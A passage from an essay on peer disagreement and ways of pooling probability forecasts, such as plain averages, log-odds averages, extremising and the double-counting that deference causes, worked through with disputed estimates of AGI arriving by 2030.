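Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks the equal-weight view ignores what the peers' shared evidence supports. Suppose two peers with the same evidence give a claim probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50. But if the evidence in fact supports 20 per cent, and the second peer said 20 because she saw this, Kelly finds it implausible that she should move as far as the peer who misread it.

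In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30 per cent, but one peer says 70 and the other 90. They meet and settle on the average, 80. On the equal-weight view, 80 is now the reasonable credence for both, even though neither has offered the other any good evidence. Two forecasters who have misread the same chart could reassure each other in this way, whether their estimates are too high or too low.

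Kelly thinks you should take other people's views into account even when you are right. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and is justifiably almost certain of it. She shows it to her colleagues separately, and they all reject it. Kelly thinks she should become less certain, although the proof is sound. In his view, the right credence depends on all your evidence, including what others made of the original evidence.

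This seems right for a perfect reasoner, but it is hard to apply in an argument. Benson-Tilsen can say that the evidence supports 1 per cent and that Demski misread it, Demski can say the reverse, and no one has a proof about 2030. Someone who has studied the evidence for years has some reason to move less than halfway, provided she remembers that her opponents may have done the same. Kelly grants that an outsider who knows only the two numbers can reasonably split the difference, and most people who hear AGI forecasts are outsiders in this sense.

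The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal-weight view is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers reject it, so anyone who follows it should have doubts about following it. That is a reason to treat equal weight as a useful starting point for outsiders rather than a rule.

### Broad does not mean moderate

If Ord is right that everyone should have a broad distribution, the probability of AGI by 2030 is still largely open. Kokotajlo's broad distribution gives about even odds, while one spread evenly over the next century gives around 5 per cent.

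The argument counts more strongly against very low numbers than against high ones, however, because nearly any serious doubt raises them. Suppose a sceptic would give 0.5 per cent on her own reading of the evidence, and she knows a believer who gives 60 per cent. To stay at 1 per cent overall, she must give him less than a 1 per cent chance of being right. A believer who would give 90 per cent on his own reading can give a one-in-three chance of being right to a sceptic who says 1 per cent, and still end up at about 60 per cent.

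The sceptic could fairly reply that the believer's view is only one among many. If nine equally good judges say 1 per cent and one says 60, she shouldn't treat the dispute as evenly balanced. But the average of the ten is 6.9 per cent, still well above 1.

### Pooling 1 and 60 per cent

Someone who trusts Benson-Tilsen and Demski equally can combine their estimates, 1 per cent and Demski's original 60 per cent, in two common ways. The plain average is 30.5 per cent. The other method is to average the log odds, measured here in bits. One per cent is 6.6 bits below even odds and 60 per cent is 0.6 bits above, so the average is 3 bits below, or 11 per cent.

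| Forecasts | Plain average | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 60% | 30.5% | 11% |
| 0.1% and 60% | 30% | 3.7% |
| 1% and 90% | 45.5% | 23% |
| Nine people at 1%, one at 60% | 6.9% | 1.6% |

The plain average changes little whether a sceptic says 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. With an average of log odds, the lower figure reduces the result a lot, which is good if the sceptic has strong evidence but bad if he is merely careless with small numbers. Averaging log odds also lets the sceptic who wanted to stay at 1 per cent do so while giving the believer a weight of 12 per cent.

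The plain average is correct if you think one of the two people has the right probability and you can't tell which. Averaging log odds makes more sense if both have the same picture of the problem but disagree about how strong the evidence is, so that each is a little off.

With plain averages, unlike averages of log odds, the result also depends on whether you pool before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both people learn something that is four times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. The sceptic moves from 1 to 3.9 per cent and the believer from 60 to 86. Averaging the two new numbers gives 45 per cent, but updating the old average of 30.5 gives 64. Averaging log odds gives 33 per cent in either order.

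The 64 is correct if you thought one of the two people had the right number. The believer thought this news more likely than the sceptic did, so you should now trust him more. If the news had an 80 per cent chance of appearing with AGI on the way and 20 per cent otherwise, his share of your trust rises from 50 to 73 per cent. Someone who keeps giving the two equal weight after every piece of news will learn too slowly.

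Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagree about whether researchers already have most of what AGI needs, so their views are more like rival models than different readings of the same one. That gives an onlooker who finds both models equally credible a reason to settle near the plain average of their probabilities. An onlooker who trusts the sceptic three times as much would get 16 per cent instead. Kelly also uses a plain average in his example of an atheist who gives God's existence 10 per cent and an agnostic who gives it 50. They split the difference at 30, whereas averaging log odds would give 25. Elga says that equal weight doesn't in general mean averaging two people's probabilities, because you may trust someone more on some questions than on others.

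### When agreement should push the number further

A pooled forecast should sometimes lie outside the range of the individual forecasts. Suppose two people both start at 5 per cent for some event. Each then finds separate evidence that raises her to 20. Someone who learns both pieces of evidence should go well beyond 20. If O₁ and O₂ are their present odds and O₀ is the odds they started from, the combined odds are

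O₁ × O₂/O₀,

which gives 54 per cent. But if both had read the same report, the evidence would count only once, and the right answer would stay at 20.

A common shortcut, often called extremising, is to average the log odds and multiply the result by a factor above 1, which pushes the pooled forecast away from 50 per cent. With a factor of 2, two forecasts of 20 per cent become a pooled forecast of 5.9 per cent. That is correct if both people started at 50 per cent and found separate evidence against the event, but badly wrong if they started at 5 per cent. The right direction to move the forecast depends on where they started, and people who forecast AGI don't agree on a starting point.

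For the two men in the dialogue, the formula gives a lower combined credence when both start from a higher one. Suppose their evidence is entirely separate. If both started at 7 per cent, by counting from the Dartmouth workshop, their combined credence would be about 16 per cent. If both started at 30 per cent, by counting from the rise of deep learning, it would be 3.4 per cent. The result falls because the sceptic needs much stronger evidence to get down to 1 per cent from 30 per cent than from 7.

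In fact they shared most of their evidence, having read many of the same papers and used the same models. Forecasters also watch the same METR charts and read the same company announcements, so there is little reason to extremise a pooled forecast for 2030 by pushing it closer to 0 or 100 per cent. Doubling the log odds of the 11 per cent pool, for instance, would give 1.5 per cent, which amounts to siding with the sceptic. Extremising makes more sense for a group whose members know different things, such as a chip engineer, an economist and someone who has seen a company's unpublished results.

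### One opinion counted many times

The coin example shows what goes wrong when people copy each other. Suppose ten people each tell you that the chance of heads is 2/3. If each has tossed the coin once and got heads, you should say 11/12, or about 92 per cent. If one of them tossed it and the other nine took her word for it, you should still say 2/3. You can't tell the two situations apart from the numbers alone. For the same reason, Elga says that 99 peers should swamp your own opinion only if they reached theirs independently.

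AGI forecasters often don't form their estimates independently. Ajeya Cotra has written that she defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because they understand the arguments as well as she does and have more practical experience with AI. That is a sensible reason to defer, but anyone who averages her forecast with Greenblatt's counts part of his opinion twice. Suppose one person independently estimates 40 per cent, three people copy her, and a fifth independently estimates 5 per cent. The average of all five is 33 per cent, while the average of the two independent estimates is 22.5 per cent.

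People in conversation can end up counting the same opinion twice. Suppose Alice's own estimate is 40 per cent and Bob's is 10. Alice announces hers first. Bob averages it with his and announces 25. Alice takes 25 for Bob's own opinion, averages it with her 40, and announces 32.5. If they keep averaging their latest numbers, they will settle on 30 per cent, which gives Alice's opinion twice the weight of Bob's merely because she spoke first. If both had stated their own estimates before hearing the other's, they would have settled on 25.

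In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Benson-Tilsen argued that groups in which many people defer will count the same evidence several times. Their beliefs become correlated, so they neglect other possibilities. The problem gets worse if people choose whom to follow based on whom others already follow. Someone who has adopted only a conclusion also can't update it properly, because she lacks the reasoning she needs to judge which new evidence matters.

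In *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025), he called the consensus that AGI will come in less than ten years somewhat overconfident, and less of a consensus than it seems. Elsewhere he has said that when he raised human intelligence enhancement, more than five people connected with funders told him timelines are too short for it to matter. If they all got this view from the same few forecasters, their agreement adds almost nothing to what those forecasters said.

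It is hard to tell how much of the apparent consensus is borrowed. When Benson-Tilsen claimed that many people with short timelines only repeat other people's sentences, one forum member objected that people normally change their minds because of arguments they didn't invent, and that most check those arguments first. Benson-Tilsen answered that you can tell when people haven't checked, because they can't offer worked examples, open questions or sensible cruxes. This test is useful, but it should apply equally to sceptics who have picked up their doubts from one another.

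Demski made a related mistake by moving his median toward the view of whoever he had last talked to. If Kokotajlo repeats in June what he said in January, Demski has learned nothing new about AI, so his median shouldn't move, though a new argument could justify moving it. Someone who notices such swings could write down what each friend thinks and combine the views once, instead of giving nearly all the weight to the latest conversation. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen advised Demski to "argue or update", which led to the dialogue.

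### Two numbers

Everyone has to defer on some questions because, as Benson-Tilsen points out, you can't become an expert on most of the ones you care about. He recommends saying when you are deferring, and to whom. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave them a long strategic justification. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting, and he knew some mathematics. When people don't say whom they are deferring to, he complains, he has to argue with an "amorphous unaccountable ooze". If they say that they expect AGI soon because Alice and Bob do, a critic can examine Alice's and Bob's reasons.

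Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, objected to the example. He argued that someone planning a career in AI risk could investigate the main strategic questions before adopting anyone's answers, and he thinks several of Yudkowsky's judgements looked doubtful even at the time. Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take up a career, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. They disagree about how much deference is avoidable, but on either view it would help to label whatever deference remains. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's 2022 post suggested deferring about what to investigate instead of what to believe, so that when someone you trust is confident of something surprising, you look into it yourself before changing your number.

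Greenblatt distinguishes his own view from his view after deferring to others. He usually states probabilities closer to the first, to avoid a cascade in which people defer to numbers that already include deference. Deferring widens his distribution somewhat, moving his median later but also raising his probability for very early dates. He thinks the difference is small, and admits that he can't fully separate the two views because he formed his own by talking to many people.

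Other forecasters could also publish two numbers, one from before they defer to other people's views and one from after. They should give the first to surveys and to anyone pooling forecasts. They should use the second for bets and plans, because it draws on everything they know, including what other people think. People with no view of their own should publish only the second number and say whom they are following.

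A full statement might read: "On the arguments I have checked, I give AGI a 5 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Alice, who builds AI agents for a living, gives it 40, and I trust her judgement a third as much as my own, which brings me to 14." Someone who has already counted Alice's estimate can use the 5. If Alice later drops to 20 per cent, anybody can work out that the 14 should fall to about 9.
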